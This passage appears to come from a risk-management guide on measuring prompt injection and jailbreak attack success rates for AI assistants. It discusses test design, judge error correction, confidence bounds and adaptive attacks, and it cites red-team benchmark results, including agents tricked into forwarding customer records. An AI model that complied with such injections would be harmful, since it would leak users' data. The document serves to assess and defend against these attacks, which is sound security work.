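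The two Grok rows give a cleaner comparison because the attacks were the same and only the reasoning setting changed. Switching reasoning on reduced the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. Sampling error for tests of this size would be about three to five points, much too small to explain the difference. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes reasoning as off by default, so a customer who never changed the setting would have had the more vulnerable configuration.

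Reasoning did not always help in Anthropic's prompt injection tests, so a company can't switch it on everywhere and stop recording it.

| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks | 88.30% | 43.47% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.6, tool use, 100 attempts | 14.8% | 21.7% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
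| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 84.94% | 90.93% |

For Opus 4.8, turning on reasoning more than halved the rate in coding and nearly doubled it in the browser. Anthropic could not explain the result for Opus 4.6 in tool use, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private. An analyst who knows only that reasoning is on can't tell whether to raise or lower the rating.

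### Three hundred cells

Suppose a company has five model versions, six deployment contexts and ten threats. Rating every combination separately would take 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 cells. But if each of the six context fields in the record had just two possible values, there would be 64 contexts and 3,200 cells.

Such a register would be impractical to keep up to date. At half an hour per cell, a single review of 300 cells would take 150 hours, and testing each cell with 200 attacks would require 60,000 attacks. Even large studies have too few attacks for a grid this fine. Conley and Chang ran nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, but when they divided the results by model and type of harm, most cells contained five attacks.

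One row per threat has the opposite fault, since it hides every difference the configuration record was meant to show. A two-level structure avoids both problems. A parent entry describes the scenario once, including the threat, asset, consequence and overall rating. Each child row under it has its own configuration record, likelihood, response and owner. Entry 14 would keep its number, and its child rows would be 14a, 14b and so on.

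Most of the 300 cells don't need a row in the register. The company may run only two of its five versions, and results for retired versions belong in the evidence file. An assistant that can't send messages can't forward records by itself. Some published results describe configurations that customers can't use. For example, Anthropic tested its models in Cowork with the prompt injection filter off to see how they behaved without it, but the product always runs that filter.

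### When to split an entry

The company should create a separate child row when the difference between two configurations would change the rating, the response or the owner. Otherwise, one row is enough, and its configuration record can list both settings.

Suppose the customer service assistant does 90% of its work through the email tool. It does the other 10% in desktop sessions, using an old ordering system that it can operate only through the screen. In the company's tests, attacks succeed 0.1% of the time through the email tool and 18% of the time in the desktop sessions. The sales team's assistant can still only draft messages. All the figures in the table are invented.

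| Row | Configuration | Success rate | Likelihood score | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14a | Customer service, email tool | 0.1% | 1 | Keep the present filters | Head of customer service |
| 14b | Customer service, desktop sessions | 18% | 2 | Require approval before anything is sent | Head of customer service |
| 14c | Sales, drafts only | Not tested | 1, provisional | Train staff to check recipients | Head of sales |

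Rows 14a and 14b have different scores and need different responses. Row 14c has the same score as 14a, but a different manager has to act on it, and an approval step would add nothing because the sales assistant already has one.

A large difference in rates doesn't always justify a split. If the email tool's rate were 0.1% with reasoning on and 0.4% with it off, the likelihood would be 0.07% or 0.28%. Both score 1, so the fourfold difference would not affect any decision. A much smaller relative difference can matter near the edge of a band. Rates of 6% and 9% give likelihoods of 4.2% and 6.3%, which score 1 and 2.

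This is a weakness of the rule, since the edges of the bands are arbitrary and a difference of three points may be due to chance. When two rates fall just either side of an edge, the analyst should run more tests before splitting the row. Until then, keeping one row with the higher rating is safer.

An analyst can sometimes tell without a test that a difference would change the rating, so the rule is less circular than it seems and doesn't require testing everything. If one assistant can send messages and another can't, or if outsiders can write to one but only employees can write to the other, the analyst can split the entry immediately. Differences in instructions, reasoning or filters are harder to judge in advance, so the company can start with one row for these and test the configuration that looks weakest. If even that one gets the lowest possible score, the ratings give no reason to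 split the row.

Rows can also be merged again. If the company adds an approval step to the email tool as well, and the two customer service rows end up with the same score and response, 14b is no longer needed.

### Summarising the child rows

Senior managers will usually see only the parent entry, which needs one rating. The company could use the worst child row, average the rows by their share of use, or give the full range. For the two customer service rows, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 18% = 1.89%. That is about 19 times the rate for the email tool and roughly a tenth of the rate for the desktop sessions, so it is a poor estimate of the risk in either.

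| Summary | Success rate | Likelihood at a 70% chance of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 18% | 12.6% | 2 |
| Average by use | 1.89% | 1.3% | 1 |
| Full range | 0.1% to 18% | 0.07% to 12.6% | 1 to 2 |

The average is the right figure for estimating how many attacks would succeed overall. If 1,000 attacks landed at random across the assistant's work, about 19 would succeed. But about 18 of those would come through the desktop sessions, so a manager who saw only the average would not know where to spend the money.

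Attacks on entry 14 are also unlikely to hit sessions at random. An attacker who sends the same email to every inbox will reach the desktop sessions whenever they process that mail, and an attacker who learns about the old ordering system can target it. In both cases, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is at least 18%. The worst-case figure is therefore the lowest defensible one for the parent entry, and the average is far below it.

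The weights in an average can also be wrong, because share of use is a poor substitute for share of exposure to outsiders' text. If the desktop sessions made up 10% of the work but handled half of the incoming email, weighting by exposure would give an average of 9.05% instead of 1.89%. Share of use can also change. If the desktop sessions grew to 40% of the work, the average would rise to 7.26% and the likelihood to 5.1%, which scores 2, although neither configuration had become more vulnerable.

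Fallbacks can also make a published rate a misleading average. In Gray Swan's strengthened coding attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, so the reported 56.87% combines a rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 with almost 90% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 might not have scored 0% on the full set, because the safety filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

If the parent entry is rated by its worst case, a configuration that two employees use once a month could determine the rating for the whole company. Giving the full range avoids this, but managers can't rank a parent entry rated "1 to 2" against other risks. A reasonable compromise is to rate the parent by its worst child row in current use and to print the range and the shares of use beside the score. Entry 14 would then have a likelihood of 2, the same as in the original register, but a reader could see that the score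 comes from a tenth of the work.

Even the highest child score can understate the parent's risk when there are many child rows. Suppose ten teams run separate assistants, each with a 4% chance of an incident this year, so every row scores 1. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, which scores 3. If any email that compromises one assistant would compromise all ten, the chance stays at 4%. The true figure is probably in between. A parent with many similar rows therefore needs its own estimate. Otherwise, a department could make a risk look small by splitting it into many rows.

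### Borrowing evidence from similar cells

Choosing the worst row is unreliable when each cell has few tests. With five attacks in a cell, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 20%. If ten cells all had a true rate of 10%, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of them showed 40% or more. The company would then rate the parent by a cell that scored worst only by chance.

Conley and Chang ran only five attacks per model for each type of harm, so they add up the results for all 15 models, which gives 75 attacks per type. These totals are enough to find the types that deserve more testing, but they are of little use for judging any particular model, because the models differ so much. For each attack strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 points apart.

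Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each cell alone and giving all cells the same rate. The analyst starts from the average of a group of similar cells and moves towards a cell's own result as its evidence grows. For a cell with x successes in n attacks, a simple version is

estimated rate = (x + s × m) / (n + s).

Here m is the group's average rate, and s is the number of attacks that average counts for. The more the rates of well-tested cells in the group vary, the smaller s should be. With an average of 10%, an s of 20 is suitable when the true rates typically lie within six or seven percentage points of that average. These invented results use those values.

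| Result in the cell | Rate from the cell alone | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 16% |
| 0 of 500 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 90 of 500 | 18% | 17.7% |

Pooling greatly changes the estimates from small tests and barely affects those from large ones. With a 70% chance of attack, the two cells with small tests would score 1 and 3 on their own results. After pooling, both score 2, which is more sensible because their results differ by only two successes.

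The method misleads when the group combines surfaces with different true rates, because it treats the difference as chance. Suppose the company has tested several coding assistants and found an average rate of 0.1%, and one of five attacks on a new desktop assistant then succeeds. Pooling the desktop result with the coding results, again with s at 20, reduces the estimate from 20% to about 4% and the likelihood score from 2 to 1. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the desktop assistant's true rate could easily be near 18%, in which case the original score was right.

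Cells are good candidates for pooling if they have the same model version, surface, permissions and safeguards, were tested with the same attacks, and differ only in minor ways, such as the team that uses the assistant or small changes in the wording of the instructions. The analyst should not pool across a setting that has already changed the rate severalfold in a test. The analyst also should not use pooled rates to decide whether to split an entry, because pooling makes every difference look smaller. The child row should show the original count beside the pooled rate so that readers do not mistake "8%" for a measurement.

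Pooling also doesn't correct for a weak test. If the company had tested all its browser assistants with only mild attacks, every cell would show a low rate, and combining them would make the low estimate look more certain. Opus 4.6's browser rate of 2.06% came from 389 scenarios, so a small sample doesn't explain why a later test found 80.41%.

For a cell with no tests, the formula returns the group's average. That may be acceptable for a new customer service team with the same setup as 14a, but it would be a poor basis for row 14c, because the sales assistant runs on a different model and has different permissions. The success rate in row 14c should stay "not tested", and the row's provisional score depends on employees noticing a wrong recipient before they approve a draft.

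## What an attack success rate measures

Row 14b gives an invented success rate of 18% for the email assistant's desktop sessions. This figure is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on how the testers designed the test as well as on the assistant.

### The choices behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues use four choices to define the quantity that an attack success rate estimates. The success criterion determines which behaviour counts as a success. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often, and a list of test goals represents that distribution. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and may do. The counting rule combines the results of individual attempts into one result per goal.

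Suppose the company runs 500 attack scenarios against the desktop sessions. In 140 of them the assistant opens a customer record it doesn't need, in 110 it drafts a message to the attacker, and in 90 it sends the message. The success rate is 28%, 22% or 18%, depending on which of these counts as a success. Only the 18% figure matches entry 14, which describes the risk of records leaving the company.

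The test requests also have to match the harm being assessed. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 supposedly harmful requests from a well-known jailbreak study and found that many were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions. They judged that answering the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and not in two. A high success rate on such a list partly measures how often a model answers ordinary questions.

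Two attack success rates are comparable only if they meet the requirements of coherent concepts and valid measurement. Concepts are coherent when the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Doctors would not compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, however many patients they had. Measurement is valid when each rate is a good estimate of its own quantity. Running the same test on both versions of a system does not guarantee this, because if the supplier trained the new version on the test material, it can score better without being any safer.

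### One try against the best of 392

A comparison in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues fails the first requirement. The study reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established method. The researchers collected one response per request for the established method. For the new method, they collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

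Even a weak attack can have a high success rate under the second rule. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's answers more random. This can happen because the single-try rate is an average across requests. If 20 out of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, 49 tries at each will still succeed on only 20. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, 49 tries at each will succeed on practically all of them. The single-try rate is 20% in both cases, so a company can't infer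 from it how the assistant would fare against a persistent attacker.

Repeating a request unchanged is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 specialised jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model. A tester who reports a specialised attack's success rate over many tries should therefore also report the rate for repetition alone.

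### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The second requirement often fails because of the judge. A judge can miss real successes and can flag failures as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly flags. If the true attack success rate is α, the rate that testers observe will on average be

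observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term covers the real successes and the second covers the false alarms. Rearranging gives

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α,

and therefore

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges.

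In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally vulnerable systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the testers observe 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. The error rates below follow from those figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
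| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected rate | (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50% | (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50% |

The correction works here because it uses separate error rates for each system. If an analyst measured the judge's errors on system A and applied them to system B, the corrected rate for B would be (60 − 16) / 60, or about 73%, which is further from the truth than the raw 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge behaves the same on each of them. For a register, this means checking a judge on the January version does not validate it for the March version.

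The choice of judge can reverse a ranking, as the strictness of Franco's panel did. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published comparison in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

People have to label a sample of runs by hand to estimate the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to calculate the corrected rate and a confidence interval from such a sample. The judge must also do better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as a TPR above the FPR. A narrow gap between the two makes the corrected rate less reliable. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

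Some judges in current use miss many successful attacks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, combining 40 realistic tasks with 56 prompt injection attacks. They used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the results. Three people then labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The judge had missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they found that the agent complied with the attack, and had wrongly flagged 13 of 151 others. A majority vote of three models from different developers caught 95% of the successes, which supports the use of panels such as Franco's.

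The company can avoid much of this trouble because forwarding a record leaves evidence. The testers can plant a fake customer record, set up an outside address, and count a success only if the record arrives there. Counting every message to an outside address would wrongly include ordinary replies to customers, who also have outside addresses.

### Small samples and repeated tries

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can miss the true rate by chance. Nguyen and colleagues took 25 combinations of task and attack that had compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 and replayed them in Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. Seven succeeded again, or 28%. The 95% interval runs from 14.3% to 47.6%. It comes from the Wilson formula, which works better than the textbook "plus or minus" when samples are small or rates are near zero:

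[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Multiplied by the company's 70% chance of being targeted, the ends of that interval would give likelihoods of about 10% and 33%, which score 2 and 3. An entry that lists only "28%" omits this uncertainty.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but repeated tries at one task usually are not. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took harmful requests that two older OpenAI models had refused and reworded each one 25 times. By the usual definition, these are jailbreak attempts. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the 1,649 variants, but at least one variant got through for 32% of the 66 original requests it was tested on.

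Those two figures also show that the successes were concentrated on a minority of requests. If every variant had had the same independent 5.3% chance of success, about 74% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, but only 32% did. The success rate varied widely by subject. GPT-4.1 complied with 24% of the variants asking for ransomware text and none of those asking for malware code.

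Further variants of one request therefore add less information than new requests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of tries per request and ρ measures how alike the results for one request are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 tries per request and an assumed ρ of 0.2, Heverin's 1,649 runs would be worth about 284 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, they would be worth 66.

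An analyst who doesn't know ρ can estimate the interval by resampling, which means drawing whole requests at random, with all their tries, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole scientific papers this way and also redraws the judge's error rates each time, so its intervals include uncertainty about both the sample and the judge. The same procedure would work for attack scenarios.

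### What zero successes show

The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 in a web browser across 129 test scenarios. This result applies to products with Auto Mode, an extra protective layer that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. The 3.70% given earlier for Opus 5 is the rate without this layer. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's test of the earlier Opus 4.8, professional testers attacked 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training.

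The true success rate can be above zero even if no attack succeeds in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − p)¹²⁹. This chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%. A higher true rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. With more than about 30 scenarios, 3 divided by the number of scenarios is a good approximation of the rate at which this chance is 5%.

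| Scenarios with no success | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the testers had made ten tries in each of the 129 scenarios. They could then claim that ten tries would produce at least one successful attack in at most about 2.3% of such scenarios. Dividing 3 by 1,290 to get a limit of 0.23% would not be justified, because tries in the same scenario tend to fail together.

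The limit also assumes that the judge catches every success. If the judge catches only a known share, the analyst has to divide the limit by that share. The limit would rise from 2.3% to 3.8% if the judge caught 60% of successes, as GPT-4o mini did in the INFUSE sample, and to about 11.5% if it caught 20%. If nobody has compared the judge with human labels, the share is unknown and the analyst can't make this correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which an AI judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. It concludes that a 0% rate from an unchecked judge sets no limit on the true rate.

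Finally, the 2.3% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testing more scenarios can't rule out a method that the testers didn't think of, and the calculation doesn't account for attackers who study the particular system. The company's register could fairly summarize the evidence as "0 of 129, limit 2.3%, browser, Auto Mode on", but not as "immune to prompt injection".

### Fixed attacks and revised ones

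*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test can miss when its attacks are fixed in advance. The researchers, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, collected prompt injections mainly from live websites. They then chose 1,024 tasks, each with an injection hidden in a web page, and gave them to seven models working as browser agents.

The first try in each task used the original injection. If it failed, one AI model reviewed what the agent had done and another revised the injection. This continued until an attack succeeded or the attacker had used 64 tries. A fixed check of the agent's answer and any changes the agent had made determined whether the attacker had reached the goal.

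| Target | Original injection, one try | Revised, up to 64 tries | Revised, goals that require an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

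The static rates also put the models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 had the lowest static rate, about a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in the static test, with six successful attacks to GPT-5.5's five, but was the most vulnerable of the seven models under adaptive attack.

The last column is the most relevant to entry 14. Some attacks only had to change what the agent told its user, while others had to make it change something in an application. Forwarding customer records requires an action, and Sonnet 5's adaptive rate was 7.90% on goals that required one, compared with 40.57% on goals that only concerned its answer. Using the combined rate of 30.66% for entry 14 would include attacks that cause a different harm.

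Chen and colleagues gave the adaptive attacker both feedback and more tries, so either could have raised its success rate. On Flash-Lite, with a 4% chance of success on each try, eight independent repetitions of the original injections would succeed on at most 28% of tasks, and on fewer if some tasks were harder than others. The adaptive attacker reached 78.91% after eight tries, so revising the injections must have helped a great deal. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is less clear, because 64 independent repetitions at 2.05% could in principle reach 73%, well above the attacker's 30.66%. Replaying the original injections 64 times would show how much the revisions added.

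The attempt budget also affects how useful a control appears. The researchers screened Flash-Lite's input with a detector that blocked pages it classified as containing an injection.

| Tries allowed | Without detector | With detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that the detector stops two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though it would stop only a tenth of them for a customer facing a patient attacker. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

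The adaptive rates probably overstate what an outsider could achieve in 64 emails to customer service. The attacking model received feedback on which parts of its goal it had failed to meet, and advice from a reviewer with access to the agent's run. An outsider would see only the reply, if there was one. But the static rates describe an attacker who gives up after one unaltered try, which is too optimistic an assumption for a target as valuable as customer records. The company should record both rates where it has them, along with the feedback the adaptive attacker received, and should never substitute a static rate for an adaptive one.

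Static attack sets also become outdated. Chen and colleagues sorted the injections from live websites by type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 different combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by late September 2026. A set of attacks from 2025 would contain none of the 133 new combinations.

### A low rate from unfinished runs

In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, with the judge finding a compromise in 3.2% of 1,599 runs. The next lowest rate was 8.4%. Because there were so many runs, the Wilson interval is narrow, about 2.4% to 4.2%. The 3.2% rate still means very little, which an analyst who checked only the sample size would have missed.

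Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. They capped the cost of each run, and many of Sonnet 4.6's runs reached the cap and stopped. An agent that stops early may never read the file containing the hidden instruction, or may read it but stop before acting on it. Either way, the run counts as a failed attack, just as if the model had resisted.

A dollar limit also allows fewer steps for a more expensive model, so some models had the chance to finish their work and others didn't. The comparison therefore fails the requirement of coherent concepts. There was a sign of this in the runs without attacks, where the judge found that Sonnet 4.6 had completed 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 75.0% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

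The study's second measure used automatic checks for concrete evidence of a successful attack, such as altered credentials, and found it in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs. Six models had lower rates on this measure, including the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The checks usually find fewer successes than the judge (15.4% against 19.6% on average), but for Sonnet 4.6 they found more than the judge's 3.2%. The judge may have missed some compromises. The checks can also raise false alarms when an agent's ordinary work resembles the attack, which Nguyen and colleagues found was the main reason for successes reported only by the checks. Since either measure could be wrong, neither 3.2% nor 11.4% is a safe estimate.

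Correcting the observed rate of 3.2% for the judge's mistakes gives an impossible success rate of about −10.5%. The correction uses the judge's true positive rate (60%) and false positive rate (8.6%) in the sample that people labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such negative estimates to zero, but doing so here would hide the fact that the calibration doesn't fit Sonnet 4.6's runs. If the judge had wrongly flagged 8.6% of the harmless runs, the observed rate should have been at least about that high, so its false positive rate on these runs must have been much lower. The rates differ partly because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately filled almost half of the labelled sample with runs on which AI judges disagreed.

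The analyst can at least calculate how much the unfinished runs could change the success rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 runs, of which 32 succeed and 400 stop early without a success. The success rate is 3.2% of all runs, or 5.3% of the 600 that finished, although those may have been the short, easy tasks. If the other 400 had all gone on to succeed, the rate would be 43.2%. Based on this data, the rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 43.2%, so the tester should raise the limit and run the 400 again. Until then, the entry's success rate should read "not established".

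### What to store beside a rate

An entry needs enough information for a reader to tell what a rate estimates and whether it can be compared with another rate. A minimal entry for row 14b might look like this (the details are invented).

| Fact | Row 14b |
|---|---|
| Result as a count, with interval | 90 of 500 scenarios (18%; 95% interval 14.9% to 21.6%) |
| Success criterion | A planted customer record reaches the testers' outside address |
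| Goals and their source | Forwarding records only; 500 scenarios by the security team, each with a different task and email |
| Attempts and counting rule | One try per scenario |
| Static or adaptive | Static; no adaptive test yet |
| Judge and its known errors | Automatic check of delivered mail; a person reviewed 100 runs and found no mistakes |
| Unfinished runs | 14 reached the time limit; not among the 500 |
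| System and date | Configuration record for 14b; tested March 20 |

The count matters more than the percentage, because a reader can calculate the percentage and the interval from the count but can't recover the count from "18%". If a supplier publishes a rate without one of these facts, the analyst should write "unknown" on that line. If the attempt budget is unknown, the rate could describe a single try or the best of 392, so the company should not compare it with its own 18%.

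## Likelihood: from a test result to the chance of an event

The 18% in row 14b is the share of test attacks that made the assistant send a customer record to an outsider. The chance that the company will lose records this year also depends on how many people attack the desktop sessions. If nobody does, that chance is zero, but if a hundred people do, a leak is almost certain.

The company's earlier estimates multiplied the success rate by a 70% chance of being targeted. That shortcut is reasonable when the company expects at most one attack a year, but it treats a year with ten attacks like a year with one. It also ignores how long each attacker keeps trying.

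### Counting campaigns

A campaign is one attacker's connected series of attempts against one deployment context. It ends when an attempt succeeds or the attacker gives up. To find the expected number of harmful events in a year, the analyst multiplies the campaigns against each context by the chance that one of them succeeds, and adds up the results:

expected events per year = N₁ × S₁(k) + N₂ × S₂(k) + …

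Here N₁ is the number of campaigns per year against the first context, and S₁(k) is the chance that such a campaign succeeds within k attempts against the present model version. The likelihood of at least one event in the year is then

likelihood = 1 − exp(−expected events).

The second formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ events a year, the chance of a year with none is exp(−λ). For a six-month period, the analyst halves λ before applying the formula.

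Suppose the company estimates from its logs that it faces 12 campaigns a year, an invented figure. For the chance of success, the example uses two results from the first edition of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer.

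| | Opus 5 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| Expected events per year, with 12 campaigns | 0.24 | 1.98 |
| Likelihood of at least one event | 21% | 86% |

With 12 campaigns a year, the company is practically certain to be a target, so the old shortcut would have given likelihoods of 2.0% and 16.5%. On the company's scale, 21% scores 3. If the scale continues with 4 for 50% to 80% and 5 for anything higher, 86% scores 5. Although the success rates differ by a factor of eight, the likelihoods differ by a factor of only four because a likelihood can't exceed 100%. The expected number of events isn't capped, so it is the better figure for estimating yearly losses.

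The formula assumes that the campaigns succeed or fail independently. If all 12 attackers copied the same email and the assistant always reacted to it in the same way, the likelihood with Opus 5 would be 2.0% instead of 21%. The formula would then overestimate the likelihood, as it does for the ten teams' assistants. But dependence also makes a bad year worse, because a company that lost records once would lose them 12 times.

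The sum over contexts shows how much of the risk comes from each context. Suppose 10 of the 12 campaigns reach the email tool and two reach the desktop sessions. With one attempt per campaign and the invented success rates from rows 14a and 14b, the result is as follows.

| Row | Campaigns per year | Success rate | Expected events | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14a, email tool | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
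| 14b, desktop sessions | 2 | 18% | 0.36 | 30% |
| Both | 12 | | 0.37 | 31% |

The desktop sessions receive a sixth of the campaigns but account for 97% of the expected events. Any error in the measured success rate changes the expected number of events by the same proportion.

### Why repeated attempts don't multiply neatly

Testers often publish a rate for a single attempt and leave the analyst to work out S(k) for a larger budget.

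Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, on an older benchmark built in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. Anthropic published one chart of the results for hidden instructions alone and another that also included jailbreaks and direct manipulation by the user. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart it used. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its newer models did too well on it.

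If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after 10 attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and about 99% after 100. Both predictions are too high, the first by a little and the second by a lot.

This is probably because targets differ in difficulty, as the requests in Heverin's test did. The targets left after the first successful attempts are mostly the hard ones, so each further attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before.

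A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this spread. It is a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape. The average probability is a / (a + b), and a small value of a means that many targets are close to impossible. The chance of at least one success in k attempts at a randomly chosen target is

1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)].

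Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. With a = 0.4 and b = 8.1, the first factor is 8.1 / 8.5, so the first attempt has a 4.7% chance of success. The tenth factor is 17.1 / 17.5, so an attacker who has failed nine times has a 2.3% chance of succeeding on the tenth attempt.

The table compares the published rates with this curve and three other models, all of which match the single-attempt rate.

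| Attempts | Published rate | Every target at 4.7% | Beta, a = 0.4, b = 8.1 | Beta, a = 1, b = 20.3 | 37% of targets impossible, the rest at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 65% | 83% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not published | 100% | 86% | 98% | 63% |

The first beta curve is close at 100 attempts but almost six points too low at 10. The second is right at 10 but 20 points too high at 100. No beta curve with the correct single-attempt rate fits both. The last column fits best, although three data points can't show that any target is impossible. The three models that allow for differences between targets predict anything from 63% to 98% for 1,000 attempts. Analysts should therefore be reluctant to forecast far beyond the largest number of attempts tested.

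The beta method has a good record in some tests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted beta curves to jailbreak results with 100 attempts per harmful request and predicted the success rate at 1,000. Their preferred method missed by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. It starts from the rate measured at n attempts and uses only the fitted value of a:

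rate at N attempts = 1 − (1 − rate at n attempts) × (n / N)ᵃ.

For Opus 4.5, with a = 0.4, this turns 63% at 100 attempts into about 85% at 1,000.

The method did worse in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of an attack that combined several jailbreak techniques. Many harmful requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the researchers added a group of requests with zero chance of success to the model. The fit was still poor because the other requests formed two clusters, some succeeding on nearly every attempt and many only rarely. A single beta curve can't represent both clusters and the requests between them. Before trusting a fitted curve, the analyst should check how many scenarios had attacks that always, sometimes or never succeeded.

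In a simulation with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 10 attempts per request gave much better estimates of a and b than five did, and that 50 were nearly as good as 1,000. They also found that rankings can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Of two jailbreak methods they tried on GPT-4.1 mini, the one with the lower single-attempt rate had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. A company that compares threats by their single-attempt rates may therefore spend its money on the wrong one.

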